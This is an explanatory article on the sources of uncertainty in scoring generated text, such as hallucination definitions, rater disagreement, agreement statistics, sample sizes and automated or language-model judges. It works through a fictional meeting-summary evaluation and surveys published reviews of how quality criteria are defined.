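# Sources of uncertainty in evaluating generated text, and statistical models of them

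## How generated text is scored and where uncertainty enters

Text-generation evaluation means scoring what a language system writes, so that researchers can compare systems or check one before release. Many different summaries of one meeting can all be fine, so there is no answer key, and a person or a program has to rate the output. An *item* is what a rater scores, usually an input together with the text a system produced for it. The *construct* is the quality the rating should capture, such as factual consistency or harmfulness. *Raters* can be people or language models, and an *automated judge* is a program that rates in place of people (older papers say "metric"). Researchers average the ratings and report one number per system, and readers compare the numbers.

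Those averages carry more uncertainty than the usual error bar covers, which is easiest to see by following one evaluation from start to finish. Jan Deriu, of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), made one up for the ZHAW blog post *Evaluating Generated Text* (2023). A team has built SummPT, which turns meeting transcripts into summaries, and wants to know whether it hallucinates less often than five leading competitors, meaning that fewer of its summaries contain facts that never came up in the meeting. All the numbers in the example are fictional, and some are also arithmetically wrong.

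### Deciding what counts as a hallucination

The team spends several hours writing a definition of "hallucination". Deriu describes a trade-off in which a loose definition leaves too much to each rater and a very strict one gives a result that means little. Suppose a manager says "we ship on Friday" and the summary reads "the team ships on Friday 14 March". The date isn't in the transcript, but it is correct. A rater who takes "hallucination" to mean "absent from the transcript" flags the summary, and a rater who takes it to mean "false" lets it pass. Neither is mistaken, because the criteria allow more than one correct rating, a condition known as *rating indeterminacy*. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) uses a related term, "human label variation", for cases where people pick different but equally plausible labels.

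A model's measured hallucination rate can depend heavily on what counts as a hallucination. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked suspect passages in summaries by ten language models as "unwanted", "benign" (unsupported by the source, but true or welcome) or "questionable" (people would differ). With the same summaries and annotators, GPT-4o's hallucination rate is 39% if only unwanted passages count, 52% if questionable ones are added, and 66% if benign ones are added as well. The same change of definition drops Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fourth place to seventh. *FaithBench* deliberately uses summaries on which automated detectors disagreed, so borderline cases are overrepresented, and an ordinary batch of meeting summaries would probably show a smaller spread.

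### Three raters, and two reasons to disagree

Three people now check each summary against its transcript and answer one yes-or-no question. Some of their disagreement is sincere, because they read the definition differently. Some of it is error, because transcripts are long and tiring to read, some claims take expertise to check, and subtle fabrications are easy to miss. Raters also differ in *severity*, a stable tendency to rate higher or lower than others do on the same items. In a spreadsheet with one rating per person per summary, all three kinds of disagreement look the same, with one rater's 1 next to another's 0.

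Telling differences of interpretation from errors takes extra information. Bao and colleagues collected some by having annotators work alone first and then discuss their disagreements, with encouragement to keep their answers if they felt confident. Agreement in the first round was as low as zero in places, although most of the annotators were specialists in hallucination detection, and it rose a great deal in the second. A disagreement that ends once somebody points to the right line of the source was presumably a mistake, while one that remains after discussion is more likely a difference of interpretation. However, discussion can also settle a disagreement in favor of the more stubborn rater.

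The SummPT team instead combines three ratings into a *gold label*, the single rating it treats as correct for each summary, and counts a summary as hallucinated if at least one rater flags it. Suppose SummPT never hallucinates and each rater independently flags 2% of clean summaries by mistake. The chance that all three raters pass a summary is then 0.98³, or 94.1%, so the rule flags the remaining 5.9%. That is about 18 of 300 summaries, which matches the count behind the 6% hallucination rate the team reports. A 2% error rate is low for a tedious job, so rater error could explain the whole result.

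This calculation assumes that the raters err independently. If the same confusing transcripts mislead all three, the false-alarm rate falls towards 2%. A majority rule would also reduce false alarms. *PerHalluEval* (2025), a Persian-language benchmark, also reduces three yes-or-no answers to one, but it counts an item as hallucinated only when two of three annotators agree. If each rater still wrongly flags 2% of clean summaries, two-of-three flags about 0.1% of them. However, it misses more real hallucinations. If each rater overlooks 30% of these, two-of-three misses nearly 22%, while one-of-three misses under 3%. The better rule depends on which mistake is more common, and the team has not measured either.

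Measurement theory, which developed around educational testing, distinguishes random from systematic error, and *Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the distinction to generated text. *Random error* fluctuates and averages to zero over repeated measurements, while *systematic error* is a persistent shift in one direction. Random error reduces *reliability*, the consistency of a score across repeated measurements. Formally, reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences between systems. Systematic error reduces *validity*, the degree to which the score measures what it is meant to measure. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but wrong (the example is from *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement by Stanford AIMS Lab). The one-of-three rule turns random error into systematic error.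 Each slip is random, but the rule only ever pushes the label towards "hallucination", so the slips add up to an upward shift of nearly six points that rating more summaries will not remove.

A shift of that sort does less harm to a comparison if it affects all six systems equally. It affects them unequally if SummPT writes longer summaries than the other systems, because raters then have more sentences to misread.

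### Measuring how far raters agree

The standard check on raters is an *agreement coefficient*, which measures how far they agree beyond chance. For two raters the usual choice is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 summaries. They agree on 90 summaries, with five flagged by both and 85 by neither. By chance, they would both flag 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and both pass 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, for a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each rater had flagged half the summaries, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

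Kappa can be low for rare labels even when raters mostly agree, and hallucinations are rare in the output of a good summariser. Whether a kappa of 0.44 understates agreement here is a matter of judgement. The raters agree on 90 of the 100 summaries, but on only five of the 15 that any rater flagged, and those 15 are the ones the evaluation is about. Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement in a way that is less sensitive to such imbalance, is about 0.88 for the same summaries. *PerHalluEval* reports AC1 values of 0.89 and 0.91 on data where the majority vote confirmed more than 95% of the items as hallucinations. Those values should not be compared with kappa values from other studies.

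Other coefficients suit other designs. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, and Fleiss's kappa handles more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, allows any number of raters and missing ratings, so it would suit the SummPT team.

Raters agree more about real meeting summaries than the fictional example might suggest. In *What's Wrong?* (2024), six graduate students took a training course and then rated summaries, with at least three students rating each one. Their alpha for hallucination was 0.764. *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (2024) reports 0.820, using a one-sentence definition of hallucination. Both papers count 0.8 and above as strong agreement. Training seems to lead raters to interpret the definition in mostly the same way, but agreement can't show that their interpretation is the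 intended one. If three raters all flag the date "14 March", they agree perfectly whether or not the team intended it to be flagged.

### How many summaries

The team rates 30 summaries per system, finds no significant differences, and rates more until it finds some. It stops at 300, with SummPT at 6% and the runner-up at 6.5%. Deriu accepts that this difference "might be statistically significant" but says it is small. His most important objection is that significance tests often leave out the uncertainty from earlier steps, which gives serious reason to doubt that the difference is significant.

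Even with those earlier steps left out, the half-point gap between SummPT and the runner-up is far from significant. The *standard error* of an estimate is the typical distance between that estimate and the value that endless sampling would give. For a rate p measured on n items it is √(p(1−p)/n), which is 1.4 points for a rate of 6% on 300 summaries. The standard error of the difference between the two systems is about 2 points, four times the difference. A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and here it runs from SummPT being 4.4 points better to its being 3.4 points worse. The gap amounts to one or two summaries out of 300. If all the systems summarised the same meetings, a paired analysis could reduce the error, but not enough to make the gap significant. Even if both systems failed on the same 18 meetings and the runner-up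 failed on two more, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.5. At these rates, a half-point gap needs roughly 18,000 summaries per system to reach the conventional threshold.

Von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, had already done similar sums for yes-or-no ratings without errors. They found that about 5,000 human ratings can separate systems 2 points apart, and that 1,000 ratings resolve a gap of only about 4 points. (Their figures fit systems that succeed about half the time. Rare faults need fewer ratings for the same gap in points.)

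Collecting ratings until a difference becomes significant further raises the risk of a false positive. If the team tests after every 30 summaries up to 300, it runs ten tests, and for two equally good systems the chance that at least one test is significant at the 5% level is about 19%. With six systems there are fifteen pairs to test, so the chance of at least one false positive is higher still.

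A Bayesian analysis of the same data starts from a *prior distribution*, the probabilities assigned to the possible hallucination rates before seeing the data, and updates it to a *posterior distribution*, the probabilities afterward. With a flat prior and 18 flagged summaries out of 300, there is a 95% probability that SummPT's rate is between about 3.8% and 9.3%. Applying the same method to the runner-up gives a probability of about 60% that SummPT's true rate is lower. This probability is easier to act on than "not significant", but like the confidence interval, it assumes that every label is correct.

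Uncertainty also depends on what the sample is meant to represent. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, which has a wider interval. Three hundred meetings from one company may be weak evidence about meetings elsewhere. The number of raters matters too, and Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, note that most researchers use only one to five per item. In their simulations, more than ten were often needed to capture the range of opinion, but adding items helped more than adding raters when only the majority vote mattered.

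### Bringing in an automated judge

When the money runs out, the team turns to HALUC, a fictional automated judge whose scores correlate at 0.45 with the human ratings. System A gets 55.3, system B gets 55.9, and this time the difference is significant. Deriu says the team still cannot tell which system is better, and I think that holds for any sample size, because the team cannot work out from a correlation how often HALUC flags clean summaries, how often it misses real hallucinations, or whether those rates differ between A and B.

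 Put plainly, scoring more summaries with HALUC would not settle the matter.

The 0.45 also reflects both the judge's errors and the raters'. Xiao and colleagues point out that a correlation between two scores cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the human labels have a reliability of 0.5, even a flawless judge can reach a correlation of only about 0.71. *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (2023) lists three sources of uncertainty at this stage: the number of items the judge scores, the judge's errors, and the size of the sample used to estimate those errors. The last is easy to overlook. If raters flag about 6% of each of the six systems' summaries, the team's 1,800 human-rated summaries include only about 110 flagged ones. If a judge catches 80% of those, the standard error of that estimate is nearly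 4 percentage points. And if most of the 110 flags are false alarms from the one-of-three rule, a perfect judge would appear to miss most hallucinations.

Pooling human ratings can also make a language-model judge look better than it is. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), judges often appeared to match or surpass people when compared against pooled labels. With a matched human baseline, people led overall on all three benchmarks.

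Today the judge would usually be a language model with a written prompt, and its results again depend on how the prompt defines an error. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 answers to factual questions as correct or not. They then asked language-model judges either whether everything in the answer was supported by the short reference answer or whether anything in it was false. Under the first criterion, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of the 300 answers from one model and missed no real errors, so it overestimated the error rate by 48 percentage points. Under the second, the overestimate fell to 8 points. For Claude Opus 4.7, the overestimate on the same answers was 3 points under the first criterion and 1 under the second. Support in the source may well be the right criterion for meeting summaries, so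 the prompt needs to match what the evaluation is meant to measure.

An error like that can also favour one side of a comparison. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, re-scored an experiment in which AI agents planned a trip together and one of them had the wrong destination. The original judge flagged any mention of a wrong fact, including an agent's correct report that a teammate had it wrong. Under that scoring, letting the agents read each other's messages appeared to raise the hallucination rate from 0.289 to 0.554. When only the agents' own assertions were counted, the effect was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The new labels also come from language models, and human checks are pending. A judge could make the same mistake with meeting summaries, because a good summary records what people said even when it was false.

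A judge's consistency is little evidence that it measures the intended construct. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with small edits to texts. At matched levels of stability, the judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit did not change the construct, and 0.319 for changing it when an edit did.

A larger test set does not remove the error that comes from the judge. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, split the variation in 350,000 judgments into *variance components*, the parts due to systems, items, judges and their interactions. With one judge and thirty items, the smallest detectable difference between two systems was 0.58 to 1.24 points on a 0–5 scale, depending on the item set. With unlimited items it would still be 0.40 to 1.09, because a judge's tendency to overrate a particular system recurs on every item. Comparing two outputs side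 by side removed most of this remaining error but introduced an order bias, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its output came first.

### Modelling the uncertainty, or removing it

Deriu concludes that this uncertainty is inherent in the task and proposes modelling it instead of trying to eliminate it. Such a model describes how a rating comes about, with a separate term for each source of uncertainty. Researchers estimate the size of each term from data and carry the uncertainty from all of them through to the final comparison. The ZHAW group has built Bayesian models of this kind for automated judges. NIST makes a related argument for explicit statistical models of AI test results.

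The alternative is to treat the layers one at a time with ordinary remedies:

| Layer | What varies | Do more summaries shrink it? | Remedy without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as a hallucination | No | Written rules for borderline cases |
| Interpretation | How each rater reads the definition | Not if the same three people rate everything | Training, discussion, more raters |
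| Rater mistakes | Slips, fatigue, missing expertise | Only errors that cancel out | Easier tasks, a better voting rule |
| Sampling | Which meetings are in the test | Yes, with the square root of their number | More meetings, the same ones for every system |
| Judge errors | What the judge wrongly flags or misses | Not if they lean one way | A prompt that fits the construct, several judges |
| Estimate of judge errors | Which human ratings serve as the check, and their mistakes | Only if people rate them too | A larger and cleaner human sample |

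The SummPT example is weaker support for modelling than it first appears. A textbook standard error is enough to show that the half-point lead could be due to chance, and a majority vote would remove most of the false alarms behind the 6%. Deriu also traces most rater mistakes to the design of the experiment, which is a reason to fix the design rather than model the mistakes. The stronger candidates for a model are the sources of uncertainty that remain after the design is fixed, such as sincere disagreement over borderline summaries and the errors of a judge that the team can check on only a few hundred items.

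A statistical model also needs data that many evaluations never collect. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that with a single rating per cell, no statistic can separate a stable quirk from random variation, so repeated ratings are needed. The SummPT team would have to keep all three individual ratings for every summary, instead of only the combined label, and ask some raters to score some summaries twice.

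## Reviews of published evaluations: how quality is defined

The fictional SummPT team spent hours on its definition of "hallucination". Authors of real evaluations often print no definition at all, and Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, counted how often. They went through all 578 papers from 2000 to 2019 at INLG and ENLG, two specialist conferences on text generation that later merged, and kept the 165 that reported a human evaluation. Those papers contain 478 evaluations, if each quality that a paper reports on counts as one. For 279 of the 478 (58%), the authors gave no definition of the quality. For 311 (65%) they didn't print the question that raters answered, and for 98 (21%) they didn't even name the quality. (The paper puts the share of papers without definitions at "just over half" in one place and "about two-thirds" in another,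 so the count per evaluation is safer to quote.)

The names that authors did give were a poor guide to what people had rated. For each evaluation, the reviewers recorded the name and definition the authors gave the quality, then paraphrased what the raters had judged, based on whatever the paper reported of the question, scale and instructions. They then grouped similar paraphrases, which reduced 204 different names to 71 distinct qualities.

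Using one name for several qualities causes more confusion than using several names for one quality, because it leads readers to compare scores that measure different things. "Fluency" matched 15 different qualities or combinations of qualities, "readability" 10, "coherence" 8 and "clarity" 4. Some authors who reported fluency had measured grammaticality, some how humanlike the text was, and some several qualities at once. A system with a reported fluency of 3.8 in one paper may therefore well be more fluent than a system with 4.2 in another.

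The figure of 15 is somewhat inflated, because eight of the 15 are combinations of qualities, one combination appears twice in the printed list, and a few of the single qualities differ only in how general they are. The basic finding doesn't depend on the exact count, though. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), a separate review of chatbot evaluations, came to much the same conclusion. It found that nearly half of the uses of "fluency" actually meant grammaticality or naturalness.

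Howcroft et al. also found fifty questions that covered more than one quality at once, like "how grammatical and readable is this text?" Two raters can agree that a text is grammatical but hard to read and still score it differently because one of them cares more about grammar.

### The reviewers were raters too

Deciding which quality a paper measured is itself a rating task, and Howcroft and colleagues tested how well they agreed on it. Nine annotators working alone reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12 when choosing among the team's standardised qualities. Alpha rose to 0.19 when they worked in pairs, and was 0.25 among the five annotators who agreed best with everyone else. All three values are very low. The team attributes this to missing information in the papers and to cases where an annotator matched one name to several qualities, which makes exact agreement harder. They improved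 the guidelines once more before the final round but did not test agreement again.

The count of missing definitions is probably much more reliable than the counts of 71 qualities and 15 senses of "fluency". Anyone can check whether a paper contains a definition, but the other two counts depend on who sorted the meanings.

Even a perfectly reliable count of missing definitions doesn't measure how much harm they did. Authors may have given their raters detailed instructions without printing them, and raters may not need a definition for a quality like spelling accuracy. A paper may also include a good definition that no rater ever saw. Finding out how much the scores would have changed requires ratings of the same texts under two different definitions, which reviewers can't get by only reading papers.

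### Standard names

Four years later, Belz, Mille and colleagues reported in *QCET* that researchers were still using widely differing names and definitions. QCET, the Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy, is their attempt to fix this with a standard list of qualities that authors can look up and cite. In *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) based the list on 933 evaluations, 478 from the earlier review and 455 from a further 120 papers published between 2022 and 2024. The list has 114 entries, though a longer write-up, *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), gives 111. The 120 newer papers added only 19 qualities, which suggests that the list covers most of what researchers in the field measure.

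An evaluation's place on the list depends on what it "consider[s] a better system to be". In one example, eight people booked flights by talking to a dialogue system. In another, 200 paid participants searched the web. The experiments have almost nothing else in common, but in both the better system is the one that lets people finish a task sooner, so both belong under "Task Completion Speed".

Evaluations also differ in what they mean by "fluency". Among three papers from 2020, one had raters judge "question fluency" without explaining the term, one defined fluency as being grammatical and well-formed, and one required correct grammar and correct logic. "The meeting ended before it began" is fluent by the grammatical definition but not by the one that includes logic. When the name, the definition and the question given to raters conflict, Belz and colleagues rely on the question and instructions,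 which seems right because those are what the raters saw.

QCET also sorts qualities by what a rater has to look at. A rater can judge grammaticality from the output alone. For other qualities, the rater also needs the input, a reference answer, or something outside the system, such as a user trying to complete a task. This distinction matters a lot for hallucination, where people usually disagree about whether to check a sentence against the source or against real-world facts.

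A shared list helps only if authors report what they did. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a form for reporting this, with a section for each of up to ten qualities. A standard name on the form shows readers what the authors meant to measure, but raters can still interpret the same definition differently. Belz and colleagues expect that two well-designed evaluations of the same quality would usually agree on which system is better. This is reasonable, but the taxonomy alone is not evidence for it.

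### Automated metrics and benchmarks

Authors who use automated metrics are even less explicit about which quality they mean. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 conference papers, of which they analysed 3,334 on text generation from 2020 to 2025. About 95% of those papers used automated metrics, such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Two people also read 50 of the papers. Only 21–36% of the 183 metric mentions came with a statement of which quality the metric was supposed to measure, and only 6% of the papers had such a statement for every metric. The two readers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49), but even 36% is low. Without such a statement, most readers have to guess whether a gain in ROUGE is meant to show better coverage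 of the source or wording closer to the reference.

The same review contains a warning about language-model judges, which were used in 46% of the 2025 papers, compared with 43% for human raters. Only 254 of the 679 papers with such a judge compared its ratings with human ones. In a sample of 70 papers that annotators read by hand, judges' ratings correlated fairly well with human ratings of overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. Yang and colleagues conclude that judges struggle with narrow qualities. The low correlations could also arise because the human ratings were noisy, or because the judge's prompt and the raters' instructions used "fluency" in different senses.

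Yang's team can't rule out that last possibility because they sorted qualities into the QCET categories by name alone. If researchers measured grammar but called it "fluency", their paper would be counted under fluency. The reported trends therefore show which names researchers use for qualities, not necessarily which qualities they evaluate.

Benchmark papers do better on definitions, at least nominally. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. They recorded how each paper got from an abstract ability, such as reasoning, to a score, and looked for evidence that the score measures that ability, which is called *construct validity*.

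The authors of 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring. Of those definitions, the reviewers judged 52.2% to be widely agreed and 47.8% to be contested, meaning that the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. "Harmlessness" is one of their examples. Over all 445 benchmarks, that works out to roughly 41% with an agreed definition, 37% with a contested one and 22% with none. (A later passage in the paper applies the 47.8% to all benchmarks, which doesn't fit the results section.)

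A contested definition is not a fault, since no definition of a concept like harmlessness will satisfy everyone. Stating the chosen definition helps readers, and Bean and colleagues recommend doing so and saying what it leaves out. It is more concerning that only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Comparing the 22% of benchmarks without a definition with the 58% of evaluations in the 2020 review doesn't show that practice has improved. The first figure counts benchmarks, while the second counts each quality in each paper. People who publish a benchmark also have more reason to explain what it measures, since the measurement is their contribution. In addition, most of the benchmarks don't involve rating text in the sense relevant here. Exact matching against a correct answer was used at least partly by 81.3% of them, while 17.1% used a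 language-model judge and 13.0% used human ratings.

Agreement between the reviewers was moderate. Two people reviewed 46 of the papers, and their average Brennan–Prediger kappa, a coefficient that treats every answer option as equally likely by chance, was 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, that would correspond to agreeing about 76% of the time. I would expect reviewers to disagree more about the label "contested" than about whether a definition exists.

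### What authors mean by "hallucination"

Published definitions of hallucination can be incompatible. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines it as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and describes this as the most inclusive and standard definition, though it varies by task. It distinguishes *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines hallucination as "plausible yet nonfactual content".

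Each definition counts some statements as hallucinations that the other does not. SummPT's correct date, "14 March", is a hallucination only under the first definition, while a manager's false claim about last year's sales, which the summary reports correctly, is one only under the second.

Even people who are comparing definitions can easily overlook differences like this. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a study of how warnings affect readers of hallucinated text, has an appendix that sorts 11 earlier works by how well their definitions fit its own. It lists six as identical, three as different but compatible, and two as conflicting. According to the appendix, the "identical" group defines hallucination as "nonsensical or unverifiable" content, but the group includes the 2022 survey, which used the word "unfaithful". A true fact that isn't in the source is unfaithful to it, yet anyone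 can verify that fact by looking it up. The appendix sorts definitions by whether they mention the models' built-in limitations, which I'd say is a less important difference for someone deciding how to score summaries.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) tries to unify the rival definitions. It treats hallucination as inaccurate modelling of a world, where the inaccuracy shows in the output, and attributes the disagreements to different choices about what counts as the truth. This could be the transcript for a meeting summary, or the facts for a quiz answer. A researcher who fixes these choices in advance can generate test cases whose correct labels follow automatically, without annotators. It's harder to see how that would work for real meetings, where people speak in half-sentences and leave much unsaid.

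Agreeing on the source of truth would not settle every case. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition in detecting hallucinations, concludes from its data that hallucination is a matter of degree and that people differ on what counts as hallucination. Some of that difference is probably rating indeterminacy.

### From an idea to a number

It helps to pin down where in an evaluation the definition goes wrong. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from social science, where researchers have spent decades trying to measure things like democracy and ideology. It has four levels:

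| Level | What it is | In the SummPT evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by the word | All the senses of "hallucination" |
| Systematized concept | One explicit definition, tied to things one can observe | The team's written definition, with its rule for facts like "14 March" |
| Measurement instrument | The procedure that produces the scores | The yes-or-no question, the three raters, the one-of-three rule |
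| Measurements | The resulting scores | A hallucination rate of 6% |

To turn the background concept into a systematized concept, researchers choose a definition that excludes some of what people mean by the word. They then build the instrument by writing guidelines, picking raters and deciding how to combine their answers. Finally, they apply the instrument to a sample of texts and check whether the measurements make sense. If they don't, the researchers may return to either of the earlier steps.

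The levels should be kept apart because they call for different arguments. Whether "14 March" should count as a hallucination is a conceptual question, and readers of the summaries can answer it without knowing any statistics. Whether one flag out of three should be enough is an operational question. If the team never writes the definition down, both decisions stay implicit in the instrument, where hardly anyone outside the team can dispute them.

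According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Both offer a general definition of a stereotype and rely on crowdworkers to fill in the rest. Workers may disagree, for example, about whether a statistically true generalisation can be a stereotype. The benchmark then mixes their views in proportions that depend on who signed up for the work.

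A definition can also fail by being too narrow. Wallach's running example is a measure of text that demeans social groups. A team might define such text by a list of linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or diseases, and have annotators count how often each pattern occurs. Annotators could probably do this consistently. But the list doesn't include slurs, so an output full of slurs would score zero if it contained none of the listed patterns. The list also misses subtler cases, such as calling people with disabilities "inspirational". More annotators or better training would not help, because the annotators would already be following the rules correctly.

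Wallach and colleagues argue for the framework but don't test it. They don't compare evaluations designed with and without it, so we don't know how much it would improve actual scores. It does seem to me to work well for diagnosing a bad definition.

### One meeting, two definitions

Suppose that in a meeting the project lead moves a release from Friday to Monday because the payment tests keep failing, and a colleague promises to phone the client, a company called Halvorsen. A system writes a summary that includes these sentences:

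- "The release stays on Friday." This contradicts the transcript.
- "Halvorsen has its head office in Oslo." This is true, but nobody mentioned it.
- "The team wants the payment tests to pass before the release." Nobody said so outright, but it's a reasonable inference.

One fuzzy definition of a hallucination is "a sentence that is not faithful to the meeting." A strict one is "a sentence that contradicts a statement in the transcript." Suppose three careful raters, Ana, Ben and Chloe, apply both. Under the fuzzy definition, Ana thinks a sentence is faithful if it doesn't conflict with the transcript, Ben thinks it must follow from the transcript, and Chloe thinks somebody must have said it.

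| Sentence | Strict definition (all raters) | Fuzzy: Ana | Fuzzy: Ben | Fuzzy: Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release stays on Friday | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Head office in Oslo | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Wants tests to pass first | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| Hallucination rate | 33% | 33% | 67% | 100% |

With the fuzzy definition, the measured rate can be anywhere from 33% to 100% without anyone making a mistake. By choosing a voting rule, the team implicitly chooses a definition. Requiring all three flags gives Ana's 33%, a majority vote gives Ben's 67%, and SummPT's one-of-three rule gives Chloe's 100%.

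The strict definition removes the disagreement, raising Krippendorff's alpha from 0.11 to 1, and a team that judged its definitions by agreement alone would choose it. But the Oslo sentence now passes, and so would any invented detail that the transcript doesn't contradict, even a false one. For example, a summary could state a client budget that nobody had mentioned and still pass. Such inventions are a large part of what worries most people who rely on meeting summaries.

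Writing Chloe's reading into the rules would be just as strict and would also produce perfect agreement. But it would penalise the system for ordinary summarising, since a good summary often combines points that nobody made in one sentence.

The choice of definition can also reverse a ranking. In a made-up example, two systems each write 100 summary sentences. System X produces 4 contradictions, 1 true addition and 2 inferences, and system Y produces 1 contradiction, 6 true additions and 8 inferences. Under the strict definition, Y has the lower error rate, at 1% compared with 4% for X. Under Ben's reading, X has the lower rate, at 5% compared with 7% for Y. Real rankings also change, as they did in *FaithBench*.

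Counting the different faults separately is better than using either definition. QCET has one entry for "Consistency with Input" and another for "Absence of Additions", and Belz and colleagues mention an evaluation of hotel descriptions that used both. For the Halvorsen meeting, the release date would count against consistency and the Oslo office would count as an addition. Readers who don't mind true additions could then ignore the count of additions.

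The inference about the payment tests is still hard to classify. QCET defines additions as content "not provided in the input", and it is debatable whether the transcript provides this inference. The SummPT team could add a rule that an inference passes if anyone who had read only the transcript would accept it, with a few worked examples of inferences that pass and fail. Raters would probably agree more often, but they would still have to decide what "anyone" would accept. If the next summary reported that the lead was "worried" about the tests, Ben and Chloe might well disagree again.

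## Experiments that change the definition or the answer format

Whether Ben and Chloe should agree depends on what the team wants from their ratings. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of instructions. *Prescriptive* instructions require raters to apply one reading of the construct, whatever their own views. *Descriptive* instructions invite each rater's own view. A platform that enforces a hate-speech policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know how many people find a post hateful needs descriptive ones. If the instructions aren't clearly one or the other, the team can't tell whether a dissenting rating is a mistake or an opinion.

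Röttger's team showed the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people, who marked each post as hateful or not. One group answered from their personal feelings and reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.20. Another group followed detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. A control group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech without being told the criteria, and reached 0.15. The higher agreement therefore came from the content of the guidelines rather than from asking people to be objective.

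This is about the best evidence that good instructions remove disagreement. But it covers only one construct and one set of posts, and it doesn't show whether the guidelines described hate speech well.

### When two answers are both right

Röttger's distinction concerns disagreement between people, but a single rater can also find two answers acceptable. Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, trace this to two faults in a task. An *ambiguous* task leaves out information needed to settle how to interpret it. For example, a rater has to classify the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" as derogatory or not. An American may read it as an affectionate word for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may recognise a slur from the Second World War. Knowing that William comes from Wisconsin settles the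 question. A *vague* task doesn't specify the boundary between categories, such as how unkind a joke must be to count as derogatory. Raters need a rule to settle that, because more background information won't.

When an item is indeterminate, meaning both answers are right, but the gold label contains only one, a judge can be marked wrong for a correct answer. Suppose a judge matches the gold label on 80 of 100 yes-or-no items, and 30 of the items are indeterminate. The judge could be right on anywhere from 80% of the items, if none of the 20 mismatches are on indeterminate items, to 100%, if all of them are. A team that knows which items are indeterminate can count the mismatches on them. If there are 12, the judge is right on 92% of the items.

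The 2024 paper demonstrates the effect only on simulated data, where gold labels understated performance more as the share of indeterminate items grew. This direction was expected, since accepting more answers can only raise a score. The scoring is also lenient, because a judge that answers "derogatory" on every indeterminate item and one that never does both get full marks on those items, although they would report very different rates of derogatory text.

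### The same votes from different beliefs

A year later the same group replaced that lenient rule with a comparison between what a judge accepts and what people accept. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts *forced choice*, in which a rater picks exactly one answer, with the *response set* format, in which a rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the possible response sets are "yes", "no" and "both".

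Forced choice loses information, which is easy to see with the sentence "Halvorsen has its head office in Oslo", which was true but came up nowhere in the meeting. Suppose ten raters have to flag it as a hallucination or pass it, and three flag it. At least three different sets of beliefs could lie behind those votes:

| Beliefs of the ten raters | Votes | Accept "flag" | Accept "pass" |
|---|---|---|---|
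| 3 accept only "flag", 7 accept only "pass" | 3 flag, 7 pass | 30% | 70% |
| 4 accept only "pass"; 6 accept both and split evenly | 3 flag, 7 pass | 60% | 100% |
| 3 accept only "flag"; 7 accept both and give the benefit of the doubt | 3 flag, 7 pass | 100% | 70% |

A cautious team might want to remove any sentence that at least half the raters could reasonably call a hallucination. It would then keep the Oslo sentence in the top row and remove it in the other two, but the team can't determine from the votes which row applies.

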